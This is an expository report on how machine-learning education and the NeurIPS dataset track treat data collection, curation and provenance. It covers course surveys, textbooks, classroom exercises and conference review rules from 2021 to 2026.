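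The figures on instructors depend less on how a page describes a course. Of 92 named instructors, 70 came from computing, biomedical informatics, data science or statistics, 15 from medicine, and three from the social sciences or humanities. Half of the programmes listed team projects or mentored research, but only five deliberately mixed clinical and technical students or gave the teams clinical mentors. Giancotti and colleagues infer that future model builders seldom meet people who have seen clinical data being produced. They did not test whether programmes with more clinicians on staff teach more about provenance.

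### Earlier evidence

The complaint predates the proposal to treat data as infrastructure. In 2017, Neil Lawrence, then at Amazon and the University of Sheffield, wrote in *Data Readiness Levels* that the study of modelling was prominent in graduates' education, while approaches for understanding data quality were less widely used. Like Hutchinson and colleagues after him, he blamed benchmarks for drawing attention to the model. This was the impression of one experienced teacher, who did not count courses.

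Lawrence also proposed a scale of data readiness, which helps to show what a course with ready-made data leaves out. Data starts in Band C, where the question is whether anyone can access it. The lowest level of this band is "hearsay data", which people only believe exists, such as records that somebody thinks the sales department has. Data enters Band B once it is legally usable and loads into a program. The analyst then checks whether it records what people say it records. In Band A, the analyst asks whether the data suits a particular task. The same customer records might be good enough to predict who will leave but not who will respond to a special offer. A student who receives a benchmark gets a file that already loads and a task that somebody else has chosen, so the student doesn't see most of these decisions.

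Even cleaning data takes skill, as Lawrence found when he tidied the records of 3,198 conference papers. The records were already electronic and raised no privacy problems, so he planned to finish in spare hours at the weekend, but the job took about six working days. Authors had apparently pasted their abstracts from finished documents, which left joined letters that his software could not read, and accents in people's names had become corrupted. He underestimated the work even though he had already thought of the readiness scale. Teaching students to clean data is therefore worthwhile, even though it doesn't teach them to question the data.

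Twenty-five university teachers, mainly mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists, spent three weeks in Park City, Utah, in 2016 designing an undergraduate degree in data science. The resulting *Curriculum Guidelines for Undergraduate Programs in Data Science* (De Veaux, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) lists data curation as one of six key competencies, alongside subjects such as mathematics and model building.

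The guidelines divide curation into preparation and management. For preparation, graduates should be able to get data from many sources ready for analysis and recognise how the way it was collected may affect the conclusions. For management, they should keep track of versions and provenance as they merge data from several places. Under the guidelines, students should also work with raw data and learn how its provenance "informs the conclusions one can draw". These recommendations go beyond cleaning and storage, and they cover much of what Hutchinson and colleagues requested four years later.

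So the request may have been new to machine learning, but the neighbouring field of data science had already made it. The guidelines are only a plan, though, and De Veaux and colleagues did not intend them to be binding. They also pointed out that a student might need 14 or more existing courses to learn all the recommended skills, in a degree with room for about ten. They proposed redesigning the courses around data, which is much harder for a department than adding a lecture. A university short of time could adopt the database and programming parts of curation, for which it already has courses, and leave out the discussion of how people collected the data.

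### Data in the textbooks

Hutchinson and colleagues had no survey to support their claim that the leading textbooks gave data "little to no space". A few examples cannot replace a survey, but they show that the claim no longer holds for every textbook and that the newer chapters on data have quite different aims.

The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a standard general textbook, has 29 chapters, including several on machine learning but none on datasets. The closest heading is "Developing Machine Learning Systems", a section of about ten pages in a book of more than 1,100. The section on the ethics of AI is about twice as long. Headings are a crude measure, since chapters on vision or language may also cover data, but they do indicate which topics Russell and Norvig regard as subjects in their own right.

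*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a graduate textbook that first appeared in February 2021, has a chapter of just over 30 pages on datasets. It covers their history, the scientific basis of benchmarks and the harms that data can cause, and about three of its pages give advice on better practice. The book was developed alongside a course at the University of California, Berkeley, so at least some students there met the material in an ordinary technical class.

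In their preface, Hardt and Recht say that theoretical courses on machine learning tend to lack detailed treatment of datasets. They had a reason to stress this gap, since they were explaining what made their own book different, but they also know the field's teaching well. Their claim is narrower than the one by Hutchinson and colleagues because it doesn't cover practical courses.

Books for people who build working systems are more likely to treat data as a practical problem. An online textbook on machine-learning systems has a full chapter called *Data Engineering*, which presents data quality as determining whether a system succeeds in use. It opens by arguing that no algorithm can make up for poor data, and that well-engineered data lets even simple models do well. The chapter makes data central for the sake of performance, while Hardt and Recht's chapter is closer to critical questioning.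 A student who read only one of the two would get a very different idea of what there is to know about data.

Besides low prestige, a lack of theory may help explain the neglect. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that there is no simple answer to what makes data good for a given purpose, and that the collection of machine-learning data has followed no established theory. A textbook author can prove how many mistakes a simple learning algorithm will make before it sorts its examples correctly, but there is no such theorem for choosing a cut-off in a census table. Textbooks therefore cover data through history, cases and advice, which fit awkwardly into a course that examines students on proofs.

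### Whether ethics courses fill the gap

Students whose technical courses skip the critical questions might still meet them in a separate ethics course. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, collected 24 syllabuses for such courses from 16 American institutions. Sixteen of the courses came from computer science departments, and the rest came from fields such as law, public policy and biostatistics. Eighteen were for graduate students.

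The team wrote 20 criteria on inclusive teaching and the treatment of fairness. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score each syllabus from 0 to 3 in four roles, including an instructor and a head of department. They also used it to look for common themes. At first the model's counts included more syllabuses than the team had given it, so they made their instructions more specific and checked the counts by hand.

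Ten of the graduate courses focused on fairness, eight on ethics, five on transparency and four on accountability. Among the six undergraduate courses, the most common themes were ethics and social impact, with two courses each. Privacy, data mining and "responsible data science" were among the less common themes. The origins of datasets were not a separate theme, though a class on fairness may well cover them.

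A course on fairness may also leave out a dataset's problems. The Adult dataset is popular in fairness research because it is one of the few public datasets that record both race and sex. A student could use it for a standard fairness exercise, comparing a model's accuracy across groups, and take the favourable scores for Black people and women at face value. *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, contains a warning about this dataset. Three of the 24 courses assigned the book as a main text, making it the second most common after Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which four assigned.

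Andrews and colleagues chose only courses connected with fairness and ethics, so their sample cannot show whether ordinary technical courses cover the same questions. The health audit is more useful here because it recorded any content on the origins of data under provenance, even when it came up in an ethics class. Of the 29 programmes that covered ethics, 22 did not reach the main level for provenance, and this shortfall is not a result of filing the content under ethics. In these programmes, critical questions about data seem to be missing more often than they are confined to an ethics course. One of the six programmes that did teach structural provenance was a University of California, San Diego, course called Principles of Biomedical Informatics, which, judging by its title, is not an ethics course.

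Giancotti and colleagues go further and describe ethics as a "compliance layer" that programmes add after the technical core. That may be true, but they give no figures for where ethics comes in a programme or how it relates to the technical classes. Testing the idea would require full syllabuses from both kinds of course, which are hard to get. Andrews and colleagues received very few when they asked other academics, and universities restrict access to many. Giancotti and colleagues want programmes to publish complete syllabuses, with stated outcomes and the date of the last review. They plan to repeat their survey every year.

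## Courses that teach students to collect and question data

Some teachers publish their lectures and assignments, which reveal more than a list of topics. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), students improve a dataset so that a model scores better. At New York University, students examine a system somebody else built, starting with its data. In an experiment by Yim Register and Amy Ko, learners fitted a model to their own grades and then wrote letters objecting to how another model had treated them.

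### Improving the data instead of the model

MIT's *Introduction to Data-Centric AI* (2024) presents data-centric AI as a branch of engineering that improves datasets systematically. MIT offered the course in January 2023 and again a year later, when it consisted of seven one-hour lectures. Anyone could attend, but students earned no credit and did not have to hand in homework.

The opening lecture, *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, repeats the complaint about clean classroom datasets that practitioners made to Sambasivan and colleagues, and adds that people are free to change the data at work. It therefore recommends four steps: explore the data and fix its basic faults, train a simple model, use that model to find further faults in the data, and only then try better models. The lecture warns against skipping the third step, as students tend to do.

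*Dataset Creation and Curation* covers data collection. It gives the example of a model that recognises a cow in one picture but not in another, probably because every cow in its training data stood on grass. To catch such faults, students learn to test a model on the data most like what it will be used on, such as the newest records or those from a place not in its training data.

The same lecture teaches students to estimate how much data a project needs. They train the model on a tenth of the data, then two tenths and so on, and fit the results to the formula log(error) = −a · log(n) + b, where n is the number of examples. If the error is 20 percent with 1,000 examples and 10 percent with 4,000, then a is 0.5, and the formula predicts 5 percent with 16,000. This works only if the new data is of the same kind as the old. More patrol records would not have fixed the poaching model from the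 interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues, because the records left out most attacks.

Students also learn what to do when people label the same example differently. A majority vote is simplest, but it gives careless labellers as much weight as careful ones. The lecture then covers methods that estimate how reliable each labeller is, including one that relies more on a trained model when few people have labelled an example.

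### A lab on wrong labels

In one lab from *Lab assignments for Introduction to Data-Centric AI* (2022), students write their own program to find wrong labels. They use confident learning, a method that one of the instructors helped develop. *Label Errors and Confident Learning* explains the method with pictures of dogs, foxes and cows.

The program first needs a model's estimate of the probability of each animal in every picture. Students split the data into parts and have the model predict each part after training only on the others, so that it can't repeat labels it has memorised. They then calculate a threshold for each animal. For dogs, this is the average probability of "dog" among the pictures labelled dog. If that average is 0.7, a picture labelled fox with a 0.8 probability of "dog" counts as a probable dog. Each animal has its own threshold because a model may give lower probabilities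 for some animals than others.

In the lecture's example, 100 pictures labelled dog pass the threshold for dogs, but so do 56 labelled fox and 32 labelled cow. Students convert such counts into estimated shares of the whole dataset. If they estimate that 10 of 100 pictures are foxes labelled dog, they flag the 10 pictures labelled dog that have the highest probability of "fox". They can then remove these pictures and retrain the model. The method doesn't need a set of labels known to be correct, but it can miss consistent mistakes, as can the similar check that an engineer described to Gopinath and colleagues.

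A coding assistant can now write this program for a student, so deciding what to do with each flagged picture is the more valuable part of the exercise. *Data-centric Evaluation of ML Models* (2023) gives some guidance. If the label is wrong, the student corrects it. If the picture belongs to none of the classes, the student discards it or adds a class called "Other". If the picture is merely unusual, it may help to collect more like it. If nearly identical examples have different labels, the student should define the classes more distinctly. In the accompanying lab, the model is fixed, and students may raise its score only by changing the training data.

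The teachers' business may have influenced the choice of topics. Cleanlab's *Learn more about Data-Centric AI* describes the course as taught by the team at Cleanlab, a company that makes software for improving datasets. The lecture on label errors recommends the company's free package. The course spends most of its time on faults that software can find, though the techniques may be good.

### New York University's course on responsible data science

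Julia Stoyanovich first taught her course in spring 2019, to graduate students and advanced undergraduates in data science. Stoyanovich and Lewis (2019) explain in *Teaching Responsible Data Science* that existing data ethics courses relied on reading and discussion, and that technical students often saw them as a distraction from the "real" material. Her course therefore teaches the same issues through programming. Machine learning is not a prerequisite, because the course is meant to reach students early and from many backgrounds.

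In the first lab, students reproduce part of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The next two weeks cover the data lifecycle. Students profile a dataset by summarising its contents and gaps, and use software that fills in missing values. They also read an analysis of predictive policing that connects the quality of police data with the fairness of models trained on it. The course starts with data, but its remaining nine weeks cover fairness, transparency, privacy and the law.

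Students return to the data in the final project, which they do in pairs over about four weeks. They choose an automated decision system, usually code written for a Kaggle competition, and produce a "nutritional label" for it, a short summary modelled on food labels. Their report has to explain how the data was collected or selected, describe missing values, and compare the system's accuracy for different groups of people. They must also judge whether the data was appropriate and whether they would be comfortable using the system in industry or the public sector. Unlike MIT students working to raise the fixed model's score, they may conclude that nobody should use the system at all.

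Stoyanovich and Lewis report that every team produced insightful analysis and that students liked the course. One student wrote that, early in his career, he had tried to persuade colleagues that choosing between the mean and the median to set an insurance rate was an ethical decision. (A few huge claims raise the mean but barely change the median, so the choice affects what customers pay.) He said the class had given him the tools to make that argument with more credibility. This evidence comes from the teachers' own judgements and the comments of students who had just finished the course, and there was no comparison group.

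### Register and Ko's experiment with personal data

Register and Ko ran an experiment comparing groups taught linear regression in three different ways. Register (2024) reprints the paper, which Paullada and colleagues had cited, in the dissertation *The Future of AI Can Be Kind*. Linear regression fits a straight line to data. A computer can find the line by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps that each reduce the error.

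The Facts group read a general description of machine learning and regression without working through any data. The Impersonal group followed a tutorial that used an invented person's data. The Personal group followed the tutorial with their own data. They rated their interest in courses they had taken from 1 to 7, entered their grades, and saw how well a line through the points predicted one from the other. They also had to consider what would happen if somebody used this poor measure of interest in place of their grade.

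Everyone then faced models that had made a wrong prediction about them and wrote to the people enforcing the decision. In one scenario, a university used the number of children in a family to predict how much financial aid a student should get. A good letter might explain that a single number cannot capture a family's needs, or that the fitted line is close for most families but far off for unusual ones, which is more specific than calling the result unfair.

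The researchers analysed the letters for signs that the writers understood the model. Learners who had used their own data based their arguments more firmly on how the model worked, and Register adds that those arguments were more cohesive. The comparison with the Impersonal group matters most because the Facts group lacked both personal data and a worked example, and either could explain its weaker letters.

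The method may have worked because people who have rated their own enthusiasm for a course from 1 to 7 know what the number leaves out, though paying more attention to a tutorial about themselves would also explain the result. Register later called the link between interest and grades a toy scenario and would have preferred to use admissions data. The experiment provides good evidence that personal data helps people criticise a model, but little evidence about whether they would collect better data about others.

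### Making data work better, or asking whether it should exist

These designs have different aims. Princeton CITP's *Ethics Education in Data Science* reports that teachers at a workshop in New York agreed that data ethics should be taught but agreed less about its goals. For an engineer, a dataset is good if it produces a reliable model. Critical teaching also has students ask whether anyone should have made the dataset and whom it misdescribes.

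The best argument for the engineering approach is that wrong labels do harm whatever anyone's intentions, and that students can learn to find them in an afternoon. Finding them can also improve a model more than clever modelling does. Confident learning, a technique for finding wrong labels, was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with 40 or 70 percent of the labels wrong. It beat several leading methods by more than 30 percent in the hardest settings. Its developers ran the test and added the errors themselves, so real gains may be smaller. Still, students can keep using the technique when today's models are obsolete, because it works with any model that outputs probabilities.

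Cleaning the data does not help, however, if the task itself makes no sense. Paullada and colleagues discuss a dataset of face photographs that researchers used to predict whether people were gay. A later audit found that a model trained on it had instead learned stereotypical choices in grooming and self-expression. The organisers of a 2020 competition asked for systems that could use students' short written answers in German to rank them by IQ scores and grades. Removing every wrong label from either dataset could raise a model's score, which would make a dubious claim look better supported. The strongest argument for critical teaching is that someone has to ask whether to attempt a task before anyone improves the data for it.

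In practice, the two approaches overlap. The MIT lecture on creating datasets covers who will be affected by a model's predictions and whether its classes are well defined. Notes for a technical course on language processing at the University of Massachusetts Amherst list "Is it ethical to collect this data?" first, ahead of questions about whether the data is public or under copyright. Stanford's *CS525* (2026), a course on training data for AI, included sessions on synthetic data and data security as well as one on the law.

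A homework assignment from another MIT course, on language processing, combines the approaches more fully. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.864 HW2* (2021), students first answer questions about hypothetical scenarios. Groups then act as researchers who must create a dataset for a given task and decide which labels to collect. MIT OpenCourseWare (2026) lists critical readings for the assignment, including the survey by Paullada and colleagues and journalism about the people paid to label data.

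In another UMass Amherst assignment, student labellers each label 250 tweets using no more than five categories, and the instructions advise against categories that cover less than about 5 percent of the tweets. The rule is sensible, because a model can learn very little from a category with 10 tweets. But if those 10 are the only threats of violence, dropping the category makes the dataset much less useful, even though it becomes easier to use.

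### A sample assignment with a missing rule

A table of student grades can show how the two kinds of questioning fit together. Cleanlab published one for teaching, and *Improving ML Performance via Data Curation with Train vs Test Splits* shows its first five rows. The task is to predict a student's final grade from three exam scores and a teacher's note. Suppose a class receives the rows below without the marking rule. The averages are an addition to the original table. The teacher should rename the grade column, because Cleanlab's name for it, "noisy_letter_grade", suggests that some grades are wrong.

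| Student | Exam 1 | Exam 2 | Exam 3 | Note | Average | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 41 | 91 | Great participation, +10 | 75.3 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 79 | 65 | Cheated on exam, gets 0 points | 48.0 | F |
| 3 | 86 | 89 | 85 | Great final presentation, +10 | 86.7 | F |
| 4 | 50 | 67 | 94 | Great final presentation, +10 | 70.3 | B |
| 5 | 92 | 79 | 98 | Great final presentation, +10 | 89.7 | A |

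Most students would guess that the teacher averaged the exams, added the bonus, and gave an A for 90 or above and a B for 80 or above. This rule matches every recorded grade except student 3's F. Student 3 would have 96.7, which is an A, so the F looks like a mistake, and a program for finding label errors would probably flag it.

All five grades would also be correct under another rule, in which only the third exam counts and the teacher gives an A from 95, a B from 90 and an F for 85 or below. The first rule is more plausible, because failing students with 85 would be remarkably harsh, but the class can't tell from the data alone which rule the teacher used, or whether student 3's grade is an error. The class should therefore write down its questions and the evidence that would answer each one.

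| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How did the teacher turn scores into grades? | The written marking policy, or further rows on which the two rules disagree |
| Is student 3's F a mistake? | The original grade record, and a second marker who has not seen the F |
| What does student 2's zero measure? | The misconduct record, including whether the student could appeal |
| Who receives the bonuses? | Bonus rates for different groups of students with similar exam scores |
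| What will anyone do with the predictions? | A statement from whoever wants the model, naming the decision it would change |

A student with a high average and a 70 on the third exam would be especially informative. An A for that student would be strong evidence against the second rule, though that row could itself be wrong. Cleanlab can check such conclusions because it planted the errors, which it says it did to help people learn. *Handling Mislabeled Tabular Data to Improve Your XGBoost Model* puts the errors at 20 percent of the grades and mentions a separate set of true grades, an answer key that real datasets rarely have.

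The question about student 2 has no answer key either. The zero is a punishment, so a model that uses it as a measure of knowledge misdescribes the student. Answering the last question might end the project, because a college that already has all the scores and knows the marking rule can calculate the grades without machine learning. If it wants to warn struggling students in time, it needs data from before the final exam, and most of the data in this table would arrive too late.

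### Obstacles in the classroom

The grades exercise also shows why such work is hard to mark. A computer can check a student's list of suspected errors against the true grades, even for a class of 500, but a person has to read an argument about whether the zero is fair, and two markers may disagree. The New York University course combines both kinds of work by putting short essays inside programming assignments, and its teachers offer their marking guides to other instructors. MIT's course on data-centric AI doesn't face this difficulty because it doesn't mark students' work.

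Questioning a real dataset takes even longer. Liem, Taşcılar and Demetriou (2024) describe one attempt in *A quest through interconnected datasets*. In 2023, Delft University of Technology invited third-year computing students to document how the makers of influential datasets had labelled their data. Doğa Taşcılar, then an undergraduate, planned a systematic review of much-cited papers from a conference on audio and speech. The papers contained so little information about their data that the project became a search through references, websites and machine-translated Japanese documentation. Taşcılar fully analysed only five papers, and researchers rarely replied to questions. The search did reveal that several supposedly separate speech datasets in one paper came from the same recordings. The project taught a student a great deal about data, but few departments could supervise hundreds like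 it.

Teachers may also lack the expertise. In *Integrating FATE/Critical Data Studies into Data Science Curricula* (2020), Bates, Cameron and colleagues studied their own experience of teaching a master's degree in data science at the University of Sheffield. FATE stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and critical data studies examines the social and political side of data. These topics had been a core part of the degree since 2015–16, but the team still named its own competencies and the wider conditions of British higher education as obstacles to integrating them further. A department starting from nothing will probably find it harder than this experienced and willing team did.

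Other departments already teach some of the missing skills. Liem and colleagues point out that psychology students take introductory courses in measurement and survey design, where they learn to choose a representative sample and write questions that measure what they are meant to. By contrast, a well-known book on labelling language data advises using at least two labellers, without showing that two are enough. A computing department could borrow a lecturer from psychology, though students would still need someone to connect the lessons to machine learning.

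In 2019, Stoyanovich and Lewis found no textbook that covered their whole subject, so they assigned research papers and told students which parts to skip. They also had to write many of their own exercises. Their students ranged from experienced programmers to people trained in law or social science, which made it hard to set work at the right level.

Time is the other constraint, as De Veaux and colleagues found when they planned their degree. A new course on data has to replace existing material, and technical students can easily dismiss a separate ethics course. Stoyanovich and her colleagues therefore also began adding material to existing classes. This takes less time and presents questions about data alongside the mathematics that students already respect, but every teacher involved has to cooperate.

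### Effects on students

Of the three designs, only Register and Ko's experiment measured an effect against a comparison group, and that effect was on letters written soon after a tutorial. None of the three followed students into later work, where good intentions can fade or a manager can overrule them.

In a later study, Register had people examine their own Facebook advertising data to learn how recommendation systems work. Participants who understood the mechanism were more likely to draw on that knowledge when explaining harms and proposing solutions. Their understanding may have helped, or the most able participants may have done well at both tasks.

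Learning a list of principles appears to have less effect. Register cites an experiment in which developers who were given the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, made the same kinds of decisions about software as developers who were not. The result supports Register's case for teaching with specific examples, but it does not prove that those examples would change decisions at work.

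Personal examples also have a drawback. In a preliminary study, Register asked students to rate 30 cases of harm caused by algorithms. Students found cases more urgent when they could personally relate to them. Some rated a case as urgent but unrelatable, and seemed to assume that somebody else would be better suited to work on it. Most datasets describe people other than the engineer who uses them, so a course built around students' own data would also have to teach them to notice when other people are missing or misdescribed.

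## The NeurIPS track for dataset papers, 2021 to 2026

The request to reward papers about data was easier to act on than the request to teach students about it, because a conference can change its rules from one year to the next. Hutchinson and colleagues presented their proposal in March 2021, and by June researchers were submitting papers to a new NeurIPS track, Datasets and Benchmarks, with its own chairs, reviewers and rules. Most NeurIPS submissions go to the main track, and most of those are about algorithms.

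Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) gave their reasons for founding the track in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*. They cited Sambasivan and colleagues and Paullada and colleagues on the state of the field's data. They also thanked several people for comments, including Emily Denton, who co-wrote the proposal by Hutchinson and colleagues, and Neil Lawrence, who devised the scale of data readiness. The proposal may therefore have had some influence on the track, though the founders did not present the track as a response to it.

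### Reviewing rules made for algorithms

Vanschoren and Yeung had counted fewer than five accepted papers a year at recent NeurIPS conferences that focused on a new dataset, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. The conference accepted 1,899 papers in 2020, according to Paper Copilot's unofficial *nips statistics*, so dataset papers made up less than 0.3 percent of the total. This is firmer evidence than Heinzerling's anecdotes about reviewers, but Vanschoren and Yeung gave no count of rejections. The low number could mean that reviewers rejected dataset papers or that researchers had learned not to submit them.

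The founders' explanation covers both possibilities. Researchers had little incentive to work on data, and those who did faced reviewing rules designed for algorithms. One was double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Removing the names from a paper about an algorithm is easy, but a dataset can reveal who made it. It may describe the hospital where its makers collected it, or sit on a university's website, and they cannot always move it to an anonymous site. Datasets also need checks that algorithms don't, such as whether the paper properly describes how the data was collected, whether the data is biased, and whether it will remain available.

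The new track therefore required single-blind review, in which reviewers know the authors' names but authors don't know the reviewers'. This let reviewers examine a dataset where it was hosted, though they could favour a well-known laboratory.

Authors had to describe how they had collected and organised the data, what it contained, how people should use it ethically and how they would maintain it. They could choose the format, such as a datasheet, which answers set questions about how a dataset was made and how it should be used. They remained responsible for the data after publication, for example if it violated somebody's rights. Hutchinson and colleagues had wanted each maintenance plan to name a funder, but the track required maintenance without funding it.

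Vanschoren and Yeung also accepted papers about better ways of collecting data, even if the authors couldn't share the data, and audits of existing datasets. Niven and Kao's study, which found the cues that let BERT do well on a dataset of arguments, would have been in scope as an audit.

### Growth and selectivity

The track accepted 174 of the 484 papers it received in its first year. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) roughly estimates that 55 percent of the accepted papers introduced new datasets, 20 percent introduced benchmarks and 25 percent did both. That makes about 140 papers with a new dataset, at a conference that used to accept fewer than five a year. Some of the 140 would have appeared without the track, at other conferences or in data journals.

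| Year | Submitted to the track | Accepted | Track's acceptance rate | Main track's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 25.6% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | about 460 | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | no figure in the chairs' reports | no figure in the chairs' reports | 24.5% |

The track's submission counts from 2023 onwards and its 2024 acceptance rate come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The main track's acceptance rates up to 2024 come from Paper Copilot, and its 2025 rate (5,290 of 21,575 submissions accepted) comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

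At first the track was easier to get into than the main track, but by 2024 the difference had disappeared. The high acceptance rate in 2021 may reflect strong early submissions from researchers who had good datasets and nowhere to send them, rather than low standards. At the 2021 rate, the track would have accepted about 650 papers in 2024, nearly 200 more than it did.

The chairs took the slower growth of 2025 as a sign that the track was maturing. Submissions to the track rose by 10 percent that year, but main-track submissions rose by 38 percent, so the track's share of submissions fell. Researchers were still interested in benchmarks. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that benchmark papers rose from about 10 percent of the papers in its database in 2022 to 18 percent in incomplete figures for 2025. Some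 authors may have sent their benchmarks to the main track or to other conferences. The rules on hosting and describing data that NeurIPS introduced in 2025 may also have put some people off.

### Main-track standards and the difficulty of ranking datasets

In 2025 the chairs of the dataset track brought it closer to the main track. They worked with the main track's chairs from reviewer recruitment onwards and adopted most of the main track's procedures. They wanted to protect the reputation of NeurIPS papers and to give equal treatment to papers that could have gone to either track, most often benchmarks and evaluations.

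This helps authors whose papers are accepted. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* describes hiring committees as relying on the scarcity of acceptances, so a paper from a track known to be easier would probably count for less. But Vanschoren and Yeung founded the track because the main track's rules suited datasets badly, and alignment could bring that problem back. A survey conducted after the 2025 decisions gives some sign that it did. In *From Art to Science in AI Evaluations*, NeurIPS reports that a quarter of the authors who responded thought the quality of reviews needed to improve. One of their complaints was that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world usefulness. The report does not give the number of respondents who made this complaint.

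Datasets were also hard to rank by the main track's methods. Reviewers lower an algorithm paper's score when they find a faulty proof or an unfair experiment, but the NeurIPS chairs observed that a dataset is less often "technically incorrect". Dataset papers' scores therefore tend to be higher than those of algorithm papers, and closer together. The average in 2025 was 4.25 on a six-point scale, where 4 meant borderline acceptance. If the track again accepted about a quarter of its submissions, it must have rejected many papers that reviewers were inclined to accept.

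The rarity of technical errors may partly reflect what reviewers look for. A dataset with thousands of wrong labels is incorrect, but a reviewer cannot see that by reading the paper. Finding wrong labels takes the kind of work that MIT students did in their lab, and a reviewer with several papers to read has little time for it.

Comparing the value of two well-made datasets is also hard. Suppose one paper offers 50 hours of speech in a language that only a dozen researchers study, and another offers a new test for chatbots that thousands will use. Counting likely users would favour the chatbot test. The chairs think a dataset that fills a critical gap in a small field may be just as valuable, but reviewers have no common measure of value.

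The chairs responded by adding a ranking. The track had 281 area chairs, each overseeing the reviews of about seven papers, and 41 senior area chairs. Each senior area chair discussed the papers in their group, about 49 on average, with the area chairs and then ranked them. Senior area chairs also had to explain in writing the merits of any paper that scored below the track's average. In 2024 they had explained their rankings in live meetings, and the chairs introduced a form in 2025 to save effort.

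The ranking gives a good dataset with lukewarm reviews another chance if a senior area chair is willing to argue for it. It helps less in comparing papers from different groups, because the tenth-best paper in one group may be better than the third-best in another. The chairs still have to decide where to set the cutoff for acceptance.

After the 2025 conference, NeurIPS suggested that future papers or review forms might include a section on "demonstrated impact", linking a dataset's features to results in evaluations. This would give reviewers evidence of a dataset's usefulness, rather than only a promise. It would also favour datasets whose benefits appear before publication.

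### From new datasets to tests of models

By 2025 the track was publishing a different mix of papers. According to NeurIPS, 84 percent of the papers accepted that year introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. That leaves 16 percent for everything else, including audits, software and any datasets presented without an evaluation. In 2021, by contrast, Vanschoren and Yeung put 55 percent of accepted papers under new datasets alone.

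Part of this change may come from the labels. A paper that introduced a dataset in 2021 would often have also tested a few models on it, and somebody sorting papers in 2025 might have called that an evaluation. But a separate count of terms in abstracts, though crude, also suggests that papers in the track increasingly reported how well models performed. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) looked for abstracts that mention binary metrics, which record each attempt as a success or a failure. Such metrics appeared in 4.9 percent of the track's abstracts and 13.6 percent of the main track's in 2022, and in 18.3 and 18.4 percent by 2025.

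The track helped people who build benchmarks, but it is less clear that it helped people who collect training data, whose work Hutchinson and colleagues also wanted the field to reward.

### The new name and its reasons

For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. The chairs argued that what researchers measure, and under which assumptions, often shapes their conclusions as much as the model's design does. As models become more standardised and widely available, the choice of test matters more. The chairs therefore wanted evaluation to be a subject of research in its own right, and hoped to attract papers that would previously have gone to the main track. Vanschoren, one of the track's founders, was among the five chairs who signed the announcement.

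The chairs define evaluation broadly, to include datasets, benchmarks, user studies, simulators, metrics and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A paper does not need to introduce a new model or outperform an existing one, and the chairs welcome negative results.

NeurIPS (2026) published a list of questions and answers that classifies well-known papers by track to help authors choose one. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet belongs in the renamed track because its main contribution is a dataset. So does *Fairness Through Awareness*, a largely theoretical paper from 2011, because it defines a new measure of fairness. A paper on forecasting the weather with a neural network belongs in the main track, even though it uses specialised measures, because its main contribution is the forecasting.

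The renaming came after several other changes to the rules.

| | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Reviewers always knew the authors' names | Authors could let reviewers know their names | Authors stay anonymous unless their dataset makes this unfeasible |
| Publication | Associated proceedings, next to the main ones | The main NeurIPS proceedings | The main NeurIPS proceedings |
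| Deadlines | Two rounds of its own | Same as the main track | Same as the main track |
| Main demands on a dataset paper | An account of collection, contents, ethical use and upkeep | Stricter rules on hosting and a machine-readable description | An explanation of which claims the data supports, with assumptions and limits |

In its call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) said it returned to double-blind review because the track's scope had broadened. Most papers about evaluation methods can be anonymized without much trouble, and anonymity protects authors who work at little-known institutions. Dataset authors can still request single-blind review for ethical reasons, or if the way they collected or hosted the data reveals where they work. The track's founders treated the difficulty of anonymizing datasets as normal in 2021, but authors now have to request an exception, and reviewers judge whether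 it is justified.

### What the 2026 rules ask of training data

The call also says that authors should explain how their datasets can be used in evaluation, "rather than being endpoints in themselves". NeurIPS (2026) put this more bluntly in its instructions to reviewers: "Datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own." The chairs still list training among the accepted uses of a dataset. Of the eight kinds of contribution that authors could choose from, three concern data: new datasets, documentation and audits, and methods for working with data.

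The conditions for training data are stricter than before, and they differ between documents. In its announcement, NeurIPS asks authors to explain how to assess a model trained on their data. In its FAQ, it goes further and requires them to demonstrate that the data improves results on a stated task. The improvement can be in accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy or alignment. A paper that offers only the "potential" for improvement is out of scope.

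The new rule's effect depends on the dataset. It raises the standard for large web crawls with no stated purpose, which would fail under it. The announcement gives nearly the same example. Hutchinson and colleagues would probably approve, since they wanted every dataset to start from written requirements.

ImageNet would pass, because its makers had the means to demonstrate its value in three tasks and did so. It would be harder for the 50 hours of speech in a little-studied language to pass. Its makers would have to train a model with and without the recordings and show an improvement, and they might also have to build the test for measuring it, since none may exist for that language. A well-funded laboratory could do all this in a few weeks. But Ousidhoum and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on languages with little data, and many of them already go without pay or credit. The rule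 could reduce the recognition available to them.

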